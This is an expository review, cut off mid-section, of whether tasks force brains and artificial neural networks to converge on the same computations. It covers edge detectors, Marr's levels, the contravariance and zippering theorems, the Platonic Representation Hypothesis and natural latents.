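# Whether Tasks Force Humans and Artificial Networks into the Same Computations

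## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Researchers who look inside networks that recognise images or predict text often find structure that resembles that of other networks, and in some cases that of brains. The resemblance may come from the task, perhaps because any system that recognises objects well has to compute certain things. It may also come from other things the systems share, such as similar training images, layouts or ways of learning. If the task is responsible, a mechanism found in a network is a good first guess about human vision or language too, but otherwise the mechanism may be specific to one family of programs.

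The best-known resemblance concerns edges. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen in front of them. Cells at earlier stages of the visual pathway respond to a spot of light in one place, and a bar of light moving across that place has roughly the same effect at any angle. The cortical cells responded instead to slits, dark bars or boundaries between light and dark, and only near one angle. Turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. "Edge detector" is a loose name for such cells, because of the 116 simpler cells that Hubel and Wiesel could sort into types, 17 responded best to a single light–dark boundary and most of the others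 to a slit. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, then found cells with very similar properties in macaque and spider monkeys.

Image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories, develop something similar without anyone building it in. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) reported in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that the first stage of a network trained on natural images nearly always learns blobs of colour and Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that respond to a bar or boundary at one angle and one width. The result is so consistent that practitioners who get anything else suspect a bug in their code. It holds across different collections of photographs, and whether the network learns to name objects or only to model the images without labels.

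Cats and monkeys may both have edge-detecting cells because a common ancestor had them. An image classifier shares no ancestor with either, so inheritance cannot explain its edge filters. But the classifier and the cat both take in images of the same sort of world, and both begin with elements that respond only to a small patch of the image. A computation is *task-inherent* if any system must use it, at least approximately, to do the task well, and *network-specific* if it depends on one system's architecture, training data, learning rule or starting weights. Finding edge filters in both the cat and the classifier does not by itself show whether the filters are task-inherent or network-specific.

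### Inside a trained network

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number. A unit in the first layer takes the brightness values of some pixels, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. In most image networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. Units in the second layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to a final layer with one unit per category. In the convolutional networks used in most vision experiments, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a first layer with 96 units acts as 96 small filters that slide across the image.

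Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph, compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, a procedure called gradient descent. It repeats this many times. Engineers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the weights, so the edge filters need an explanation.

The vocabulary for what forms inside a network comes largely from interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a team at OpenAI, defined three terms that recur throughout the debate.

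A *representation* is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer. One photograph gives one number per unit, and that list of numbers marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. (Olah and colleagues apply the word to the whole space.)

A *feature* is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that a single unit or a direction in the network responds to. A *direction* is a weighted sum of the activity of several units. Directions matter because a single unit can respond to unrelated features. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that the team studied most closely, one unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

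A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to cars. Its weights let window features excite it in the upper part of the region it covers and wheel features excite it in the lower part. The next layer has no clean car unit. The car feature is spread over several units that respond mainly to dogs, and a later layer can still recover it as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Two networks could therefore contain the same features even though no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. Anyone comparing them has to decide beforehand whether that would count as a match.

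### Marr's three levels

The phrase "the same computation" is ambiguous even when applied to a well-understood machine. In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr separated its meanings by describing a supermarket cash register at three levels.

The level of computational theory concerns what a machine does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. For Marr, these conditions determine that addition is the right operation, however the machine works inside.

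The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine does it: the notation it uses for the numbers and the procedure that works on that notation. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. (Marr calls the notation itself a representation, a slightly different use of the word from the one above.) In decimal, the usual procedure adds the columns from right to left and carries a digit when a column's sum exceeds nine. The same notation often allows several procedures, some faster and others more tolerant of errors.

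The level of hardware covers the physical parts: gears, transistors or nerve cells.

Suppose a child with a pencil, a pocket calculator that works in decimal, and a computer that converts to binary and back all add 27 and 15. All three get 42, so at the top level they carry out the same computation. At the level of the algorithm, the child and the calculator may be alike, since both may carry a one out of the right-hand column, while the computer adds 11011 to 1111. In hardware, the calculator and the computer are alike and the child differs. Each level groups the three differently, so saying that two of them "compute the same thing" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the level.

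Marr had met this problem in his own work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. He and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for it, one in 1976 and one in 1979, based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the 1976 algorithm but does use something roughly like the 1979 one. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when the input is poor or incomplete.

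Two networks that have learned to label the same photographs equally well agree at the top level more or less by construction, so the claim that a task forces a computation is interesting only as a claim about algorithms. Whether a task forces a computation also depends on the range of inputs. A cash register that only added one-digit prices could look up each answer in a table of a hundred sums and never carry. With longer prices, that table is useless and some form of carrying is hard to avoid. A *task* therefore has to mean both the mapping from inputs to correct outputs and the inputs the system must handle.

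Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, adapted Marr's scheme to distinguish four kinds of agreement between networks. Networks agree *functionally* if they give the same outputs, and *algorithmically* if they produce them by the same steps, as when two networks that sort lists have learned the same sorting procedure. They agree in *representation* to the extent that their activity contains the same information, and in *implementation* if individual components do the same specialised job in each. All four come in degrees, and one does not guarantee another. For example, two language models might both track each word's position in the text but use that information for different purposes.

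### Many ways to carry out one function

Philosophers have long had reason to expect differences below the top level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ greatly. If the theory were true, they would all have to share one physical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain, and Putnam thought this almost certainly false. He held that pain is *multiply realizable*, meaning that different physical states can play the same role. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. One psychological kind may correspond to many dissimilar physical kinds, so the laws of psychology will not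 reduce neatly to those of physics. The usual analogy is to software. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* uses the command "copy", which runs on many kinds of hardware that have no single physical process in common.

Putnam's original point was about hardware, but by 1988 he had extended it to computation, arguing that systems in different computational states can share a mental state. The later version is the one relevant to networks. If many algorithms can do the same job, we should expect two systems that learned it separately to differ. If they turn out alike, something must have narrowed the range of algorithms they could learn.

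Networks can perform the same task in different ways. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs exactly the same, and a layer of 96 units allows about 10^150 such orderings, but this only relabels the units. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) gives a more serious example, from the layer where edge filters appear. Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly the filters in that layer, taken together, respond to coarse, medium and fine detail in an image. This profile was very similar across trained networks, with correlations of 0.97 or higher between networks with different random starts and 0.80 to 0.92 between two different architectures. They then fixed the first layer at random filters and trained only the layers above it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, deep networks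 performed about as well as before, because the later layers learned to compensate. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so that no set of filters could be the right one for recognising the categories. The usual profile still appeared, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 to the networks trained on true labels.

So the networks agreed on something that the task did not require. Chowers and Weiss traced the agreement to the images and to gradient descent. In a simplified network that they could analyse mathematically, the profile depends only on the statistics of small image patches and the size and number of training steps. With endless training, the filters' sensitivity to each pattern of detail becomes inversely proportional to the strength of that pattern in the images. The result is limited because the profile measures sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, not whether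 a filter is shaped like an edge. Also, Yosinski and colleagues, working with the much larger ImageNet collection, found that random weights in the lower layers did worse than learned ones. Still, the experiment shows that we can't conclude a task requires a computation just because every network trained on it performs that computation.

Critics of Putnam and Fodor raise a difficulty that also applies to convergence. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realizability owes much of its appeal to a mismatch of grain. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that an octopus and a human share "pain", but they describe brain states finely, so that the two share nothing. Bechtel and Mundale argued that much of the variety disappears when both are described at the same grain. Lawrence Shapiro made the related point that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do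 not pull corks in two different ways, since the metal has no bearing on the job. Whether systems converge also depends on the grain of description. Any two image classifiers "detect edges" under a loose enough description, while no two networks have anything in common under a strict enough one. A claim that systems converge therefore means little unless it specifies which differences count.

### From convergent learning to universality

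In machine learning, the question first arose as one about repeatability. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. Each network named the right category, out of a thousand, for just under 59% of test images. The researchers then recorded every unit's activity across those images and matched each unit in one network to the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Agreement was highest in that layer and lowest in the fourth. Some units had no counterpart, and some groups of units represented the same information as a group in another network without matching one to one. The results were therefore mixed, even though the shared design and training images strongly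 favoured agreement.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general thesis, which they named *universality*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of their three claims about neural networks, after the claims that features are the basic units and that weights connect features into circuits. They called all three speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence for universality was a couple of simple visual features that recurred in several architectures, and they described it as anecdotal. They did not consider correlated activity of the kind Li and colleagues measured sufficient evidence, since a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures while being different features. They wanted to see the same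 features, connected by the same pattern of weights, in many models. Much of their research programme depended on whether universality holds. If it does, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

A year later Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, went further in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He was most impressed that networks with different architectures and training data form the same circuits as well as the same features. He found it tempting to think that the same things form in humans, and that networks may be discovering "the basic building blocks of vision", though he offered this as a "maybe". This is a much larger idea than repeatability, because it attributes the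 agreement to vision itself rather than to any particular network.

Later work has proposed three main explanations for the agreement. According to the contravariance principle, it comes from the difficulty of the task, because fewer systems can solve a harder task and those that can are more alike. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge because they all come to represent the same world. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is that each system's own circumstances shape what it computes. "Umwelt" is a German word for the surroundings as a particular animal experiences them.

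## The view that hard tasks leave few possible solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle to explain why artificial networks resemble brains. Convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, without brain recordings, also predict how neurons respond in a monkey's visual pathway. Early layers predict responses in V1, which contains edge-detecting cells, intermediate layers predict those in a later area, V4, and late layers predict those in inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the pathway. The predictions come from an encoding model, a regression that estimates each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of a layer's units.

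### The no-miracles argument

Critics dismissed such fits as curve-fitting. Cao and Yamins answered with an argument from the philosophy of science, citing a 1975 essay by Hilary Putnam. If our scientific theories were false, their success at prediction would be a miracle, so we have reason to think they are at least roughly true. The argument is most convincing for predictions that are hard to get right by luck. If the structure of DNA had been very unlike Watson and Crick's model, for example, X-ray photographs would probably not have shown the pattern of spots they did. Cao and Yamins think the responses of visual neurons to new images are similarly hard to predict by luck, since the wrong predictions outnumber the right ones by many orders of magnitude. They argue that the good fit would be a great coincidence if the networks' task and general layout had nothing to do with how the brain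 works.

Their evidence that the prediction is hard is that other candidates did worse: untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to a different brain area, and even neurons from a different brain area. Models that were given the correct category of every object, instead of having to work it out from pixels, also did worse.

This is a good reason to believe that the networks and the brain share something, but it is weaker evidence that the task is responsible. Cao and Yamins credit both the task and the architecture, and the architecture is not fully independent of the brain. The engineers who built the networks knew little neuroscience, but they drew on earlier designs that neuroscience had inspired. The comparison with untrained networks holds the architecture fixed, so training clearly adds something. But training exposes a network to natural images as well as to a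 task, and the networks that Chowers and Weiss trained on random labels acquired much of the usual first layer from the images alone. Cao and Yamins also acknowledge that philosophers still dispute the original no-miracles argument.

### Evolution and training as searches

Cao and Yamins argue that a network and a brain would arrive at similar mechanisms because both result from a search for something that works. Training searches through possible weights for a network that does well at its task. Evolution, together with development and learning, searches through possible brains for one that produces useful behaviour. The network's architecture corresponds to the animal's anatomy, the measure of error to an evolutionary goal, and the learning rule to the natural processes of change.

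Proponents of this view picture all possible settings of a system as a landscape in which height represents success at the task. If the landscape has a single peak, every successful system must be near it and has its features because the task requires them. If there are many peaks far apart, the one that a species' brain occupies is an accident of history, and a network trained on the same task could easily end up on a different one.

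We often can't tell from living animals whether a task has few solutions or many. A mechanism they share may be the only one that works, or it may be inherited, as the edge-detecting cells of cats and monkeys may be. Artificial networks help because researchers can retrain them from a new starting point and with a different goal. Cao and Yamins therefore expect networks to resemble the brain only where the task was demanding enough to outweigh the effects of evolutionary history. They list many reasons why it might not be: neurons and computer chips work at different speeds, brains have to save energy, evolution often produces solutions that aren't the best possible, and some traits spread by chance. Their working assumption, which they would drop where it fails, is that selection for a stable function shaped the part of the brain under study.

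### From fewer solutions to similar ones

The *contravariance principle* holds that the harder a task is, the more alike its solutions are likely to be. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories, so two that succeed are more likely to have the same working parts. Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. The solutions to the harder task are then a subset of the solutions to the easier one, so they can't be more numerous. Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but one with practical consequences. Neuroscientists usually simplify a task until they can understand it fully. If the principle is right, this is a mistake, because a simplified task has many unrelated solutions, and we may learn little about the brain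 from a model that solves it. Cao and Yamins recommend starting with the difficult natural task and using networks only just large enough to do it.

The tautology covers only the number of solutions, but the conclusion about brains requires the solutions to be similar. Suppose that five solutions to an easy task lie along a line at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and that a harder version rules out the middle three. The average distance between two solutions rises from 4.4 to 10. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, objects to the principle because a few very different solutions leave a system more variety than many nearly identical ones. It proposes to settle the matter by removing some parameters from a model of movement and measuring which behaviours disappear.

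The definition of difficulty is also narrow. It ranks two tasks only when every solution to one also solves the other, and most pairs of tasks, such as recognising faces and playing chess, are not related this way. To show that hard tasks produce similar solutions, someone had to define difficulty for any task, define similarity between networks, and explain why difficulty leads to similarity.

### Weak and strong alignment

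In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) gave definitions of this kind and proved theorems from them. They consider two networks, A and B, built from layers like those described earlier, except that each unit also adds a constant to its total. A nonlinear step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative totals with zero. The theorems also cover softplus, log(1 + e^t), which is a smooth version of ReLU.

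The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a single affine map turns A's totals into B's for every input in the task. An affine map, E(z) = Tz + a, multiplies the list of totals z by a matrix T, which can mix the units in any proportions, and then adds a list of constants a. For weak alignment, the map must also keep distinct points distinct, so that it loses no information. Most comparisons between networks and brains measure something close to weak alignment, and there is a separate dispute about whether such a measure is too lenient.

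*Strong alignment*, or axis alignment, means that the individual units match. Each unit in A has its own partner in B, and the partner's total is a fixed multiple of the unit's own. For ReLU the multiple can be any number except zero. Rescaling is allowed because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes. For softplus the totals must be equal.

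The nonlinearity makes most mixtures of units detectable, so strong alignment is a less strict demand than it looks, even though there are endless ways to mix units and only a limited number of ways to pair them. Suppose network A has two ReLU units whose totals are the two inputs. Network B also has two ReLU units, but it first rotates the inputs by 45 degrees. Its first total is the first input minus the second, and its second total is their sum, each divided by the square root of 2.

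| Totals in A | Totals in B | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |

The networks are perfectly weakly aligned before the ReLU, because the rotation is an affine map, but not after it. No map, affine or not, could then recover B's activity from A's, because the last two inputs both give (0, 0) in A but give different activity in B. Nor could any map recover A's activity from B's, because (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) both give (0, 0) in B but give different activity in A.

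The same difference appears in where the two networks bend. A ReLU unit's response is linear on either side of zero and bends at zero. Network A therefore bends where one of the inputs is zero, and network B bends along the two diagonals. An affine map can stretch or tilt a bent surface, but it can't move or remove a bend. So if the next layer gives some weight to all four units, A and B can't be weakly aligned there. The core of Yamins and Nayebi's proof for ReLU is this argument in reverse. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step, their bends have to be in the same places, so their units have to match.

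### Used axes and the weak–strong theorem

Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit's axis *used* if the unit's total is positive for some inputs in the task and negative for others, and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. A unit whose total is always negative contributes nothing, and one whose total is always positive computes only a weighted sum, which the next layer could absorb. Two units with their crease in the same place count as one.

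Their measure of difficulty, m, is the smallest number of used axes that a given layer can have among networks of a fixed general design that do the task to a required accuracy. For example, a network with a single hidden layer might have to output the absolute value of a number between −1 and 1. The graph of the correct answer has one corner, at zero, so m is 1. If the graph is instead a zigzag with ten corners, m is 10. Allowing more error lowers m, because the network can approximate the zigzag with fewer corners. The measure is consistent with Cao and Yamins' definition, because if every solution to one task also solves another on the same inputs, m can't be lower for the first task. It also ranks tasks that their definition leaves unranked. But m depends on the design of the network and the choice of layer as well as on the task.

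The *weak–strong theorem* applies to two networks, A and B, that are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Given conditions that keep the creases distinct, every used axis of A at the earlier layer matches a different axis of B. A network needs at least m used axes to do the task, so at least m/d of A's units match, where d is the number of units in A's layer. In a layer of 100 units, at least 80% of the units have an exact match if the task requires 80 used axes, and at least 15% do if it requires 15.

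Difficulty matters here because an easy task can leave most units free to differ, while a task that needs every unit forces them all to match. But the theorem assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at two layers. It shows that this weak alignment leads to a stricter kind, but it doesn't explain why the networks would align at all.

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version. It subtracts a penalty from m/d that grows with the square of the alignment errors:

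share of units that nearly match ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors at the two layers, ‖W‖ is the size of the weights between them in B, and the constant κ reflects how much error a badly matched unit must cause. In an invented example where d is 100, m is 80, ‖W‖ is 2 and both errors are 0.1, a κ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.09, so at least 71% of the units nearly match. If κ is 0.03 instead, the penalty is 1 and the formula no longer guarantees that any units nearly match. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is greater than zero, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the errors do. But they haven't calculated κ for any actual network, so we can't yet use the formula to work out how many units in two particular networks should match.

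### Zippering back from the last layer

The argument still lacks an explanation of why networks should be weakly aligned in the first place. Yamins and Nayebi found a clue in a 2025 experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who trained several image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, a network from 2012, from different random starts. The totals in one network predicted the totals in another quite well at every layer. The networks became less similar after each nonlinear step, then more similar again at the next layer's totals.

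The *zippering theorem* needs agreement only at the last layer. Suppose that an affine map turns A's final totals into B's. Each network builds its final totals as a weighted sum of the bent responses of the units one layer down, so the two sums describe the same function. If every unit leaves a crease of its own, each crease in one sum must have a counterpart in the other, and the units one layer down must match. Now that layer agrees, and the same reasoning applies to the layer before it, and so on back through the network. (Softplus has no creases, so for softplus networks the proof identifies each unit by a different mathematical signature.)

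There are exceptions. For example, A and B would produce the same outputs through different internal computations if someone inserted several layers that together leave their input unchanged at one depth in A and at another in B. Yamins and Nayebi show that their conditions rule out most such cases, and that a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being one of the rest.

In the approximate version of this theorem, an error at one layer can grow by some factor at the layer before it, which limits how far back the theorem can guarantee agreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this factor is 2 at every layer, each layer has 100 ReLU units, the error at the last layer is 0.05, and a match must score at least 0.9 out of 1. As long as the errors stay within the range where the theorem applies, at least 99% of units match one layer back, 96% two layers back, 84%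 three back and 36% four back. At five layers back, the theorem guarantees nothing. In deep networks, the agreement at the output would have to be extremely close, or the factors small, for the theorem to guarantee much about the early layers, where the edge filters are.

### Nayebi's result on memory

Nayebi, one of the two authors, had proved a related result earlier in 2026 in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. It assumes nothing about layers or nonlinearities. It concerns agents that see only part of their surroundings and have to bet on what will happen if they act in a certain way. An agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible bettor.

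Suppose an agent watches someone either put a coin in a box or leave the box empty, then close the lid. Both histories end with the same view of a closed box. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way on whether a coin will appear when the box opens, and it must lose in one of them. The argument also works when the outcomes are uncertain. If a coin is 75% likely after one history and 25% likely after the other, an agent that can't tell them apart wins half of its bets on average, when it could have won three-quarters. Its regret, the fraction of achievable wins it misses, is a third. To bring its regret close to zero, an agent has to remember every difference that would reverse a confident bet.

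Nayebi then requires the agent's memory to be minimal, meaning that it records no other differences. For example, if no bet depends on which hand held the coin, a minimal memory doesn't record the hand. Two minimal agents whose regret on the same bets approaches zero must therefore divide their possible histories into the same groups. They may label the groups differently, but an invertible map translates each agent's memory states into the other's.

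The result covers any agent, however it is built, but the conclusion is correspondingly weak. The translation could be arbitrarily complicated, whereas the zippering theorem matches single units. Knowing what an agent remembers also doesn't tell us how it computes it, so in Gurnee and colleagues' terms, the agents share a representation but may differ in algorithm. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of minimality, because the bets force an agent to keep certain distinctions but don't stop it from keeping others.

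### Whether real systems meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable". That depends on several conditions that nobody has yet checked in a real system.

Agreement at the last layer is a stronger condition than success at the task. If the task is to output particular numbers, two networks that both succeed will agree. But in image classification, the correct label determines only which of a thousand scores is highest. Two classifiers could label every photograph correctly while their other 999 scores bear no simple relation to each other, and the zippering theorem wouldn't apply to them. Real classifiers also make mistakes, and not always the same ones. With brains, it isn't clear what counts as the last layer, since an animal's behaviour isn't a list of scores.

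Networks may also be larger than the task requires. If m stays at 80 and the layer grows from 100 units to 400, the guaranteed share of matching units falls from 80% to 20%. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not with the total number of weights, which is usually enormous. They guess that m/d is "often not tiny" in practice, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is indirect at best. Bigger models may improve because they do more or because they are easier to train, and neither explanation establishes how many of their units the task strictly requires. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring this by removing units or narrowing layers until performance drops. Until that is done, Li and colleagues' finding of unmatched units in networks of the same design is a reason for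 caution.

The condition of a shared architecture allows networks to differ in width and depth as long as their layers can be paired up. In one extension, units in a single layer can match units spread over several layers of a deeper network. That extension fails if several units in one network together do what a single unit does in the other. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this would take a coincidence in ordinary networks, but they accept that some designs might encourage it. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, they find that matching should occur inside each block and not in the running total that passes from block to block. The total can be rotated freely without affecting the computation, so comparing its individual units could miss a real match elsewhere.

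Both networks must also use the same nonlinearity. A network of softplus units computes a smooth function, so it can never exactly match a network with ReLU units that contribute to its output, because those units produce corners. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for several other common functions, but none of these functions exactly describes a nerve cell, which fires in discrete pulses and adapts over time. The theorems can therefore apply at most to a simplified description of the brain.

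Training might also favour the exceptions to the zippering theorem. They have zero probability if weights are random, but gradient descent doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this problem, but they leave the question open. The theorems do have the advantage of applying whatever the learning rule, so any two networks that meet the conditions will match. But when two real networks match, the theorems don't show that the task was the cause, since a shared learning rule can also produce agreement. Yamins and Nayebi also cite experiments on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, in which harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike.

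Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are minimal, because extra neurons use energy and evolution favours efficiency. But a network can be efficient in more than one way. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied networks that have to hold a stimulus in memory and recall it later. Networks that kept their connections weak tended to store the stimulus in slow, persistent activity, while those that kept their activity low tended to rely on brief bursts of amplification. Both kinds did the task. A defender of contravariance could fairly answer that recalling one stimulus is an easy task, and that the principle predicts varied solutions to easy tasks. Even so, an energy-efficient brain need not be minimal. It might use little energy per neuron and keep many near-duplicate neurons, which would protect it against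 noise and cell death.

These results all concern systems that do the same task. They don't explain why a network trained on photographs and one trained on text represent things in partly similar ways, which Yamins and Nayebi regard as a separate phenomenon.

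## The view that models converge because they represent the same world

A network that predicts the next word in a text and a network that learns from photographs have no task in common, so the difficulty of a shared task can't explain any similarity in how they arrange things. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute such similarity to the data. Photographs and sentences record the same world, so they share many regularities. The researchers hypothesize that networks with different goals and different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall, not the objects that cast them. In the analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and a model that learned enough about either would recover the same objects.

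Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that would make models more alike as they grow. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations work for all of a set of tasks than for any single one, which is the contravariance principle applied to many tasks. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, large networks can come close to it, while small ones fall short in different ways. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in needlessly complicated ways, but training seems to favour simple fits, and they suppose that this bias grows with the size of the network.

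### One world behind pictures and words

These pressures don't establish what the models would converge on. For that, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised world in which events happen one after another and each kind of sensor gives every event its own label, such as a picture or a word. A *contrastive learner* sees pairs of labels and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It turns each label into a list of numbers, and scores a pair by the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). For the best possible learner, this score equals the *pointwise mutual information* of the two labels, plus a constant:

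PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose smoke and fire each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, they would form 1% of nearby pairs. If they form 5% instead, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5, or about 1.6. Replacing every picture with its word changes none of these frequencies, so a learner that sees only words learns the same inner products as one that sees only pictures. The argument doesn't require the task to be hard.

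The argument requires the labels to be one-to-one, and real pictures and captions aren't. Thousands of photographs fit the caption "a dog", and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Under a later theorem, models from another family of learners agree up to a single rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) argues that the theorem's proof is vacuous in the idealised model it uses, where every view determines the state of the world.

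Colour comes closer to the ideal case. Huh and colleagues measured how often colours occur near each other in small photographs and separately extracted representations of colours from language models. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The main evidence comes from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Huh and colleagues ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in a vision model's representation, and for its caption, the ten other captions closest to it in a language model's. The *nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of the ten images whose captions are also among the ten captions, averaged over all the images.

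Here is an invented example with six photographs and two neighbours each:

| Photograph | Nearest two by image | Nearest two by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | husky, cat | husky, cat | 2 |
| Husky | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 2 |
| Cat | husky, wolf | husky, wolf | 2 |
| Fire engine | tomato, ambulance | ambulance, tomato | 2 |
| Ambulance | fire engine, tomato | fire engine, tomato | 2 |
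| Tomato | fire engine, ambulance | cat, husky | 0 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.83, but two unrelated models would still score 0.4 on average, because for each photograph a model picks two of the other five. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours picked per item and n is the number of items. For ten neighbours among 1,024 images, it is just under 0.01.

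Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, and the trend was close to a straight line. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so even the best-matched models shared, on average, fewer than two neighbours out of ten. That score is about 16 times the chance score for a single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

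"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did. This fits the hypothesis that models converge because they represent the same world. But some of the models were trained on computer-generated images, so some of the variation may come from their training data rather than their capability.

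### Concepts that carry over between observers

John Wentworth's broader *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different kinds of mind that learn about the same environment will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one mind to another.

They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that once we know the latent, one observation gives no further information about the other. *Redundancy* means that we can work out the latent from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. We can work out the temperature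 from either portion, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one portion by observing those in the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it, because his must also account for everything that links the two observations. The temperature shows up in both observations, so a latent that left it out would leave some of the link unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either observation as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the link. Alice can therefore be sure that his latent determines hers only if each observation alone determines hers, which is the redundancy condition.

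The theorem still holds with small errors in both conditions, which matters because few real concepts meet them exactly. But it is much weaker than the hypothesis. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The theorem also requires that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observations. And Bob's latent could be the position and speed of every molecule in one portion of the gas. The temperature can be calculated from these, but Bob's model need not represent it separately.

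### When equal predictions fix a representation

An *identifiability theorem* shows that a model's predictions determine its internal quantities, up to a stated class of changes. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved one for networks that choose among possible answers, including the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. Such a network turns an input x into M numbers, f(x), and each possible answer y into M numbers, g(y). The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where · is the inner product.

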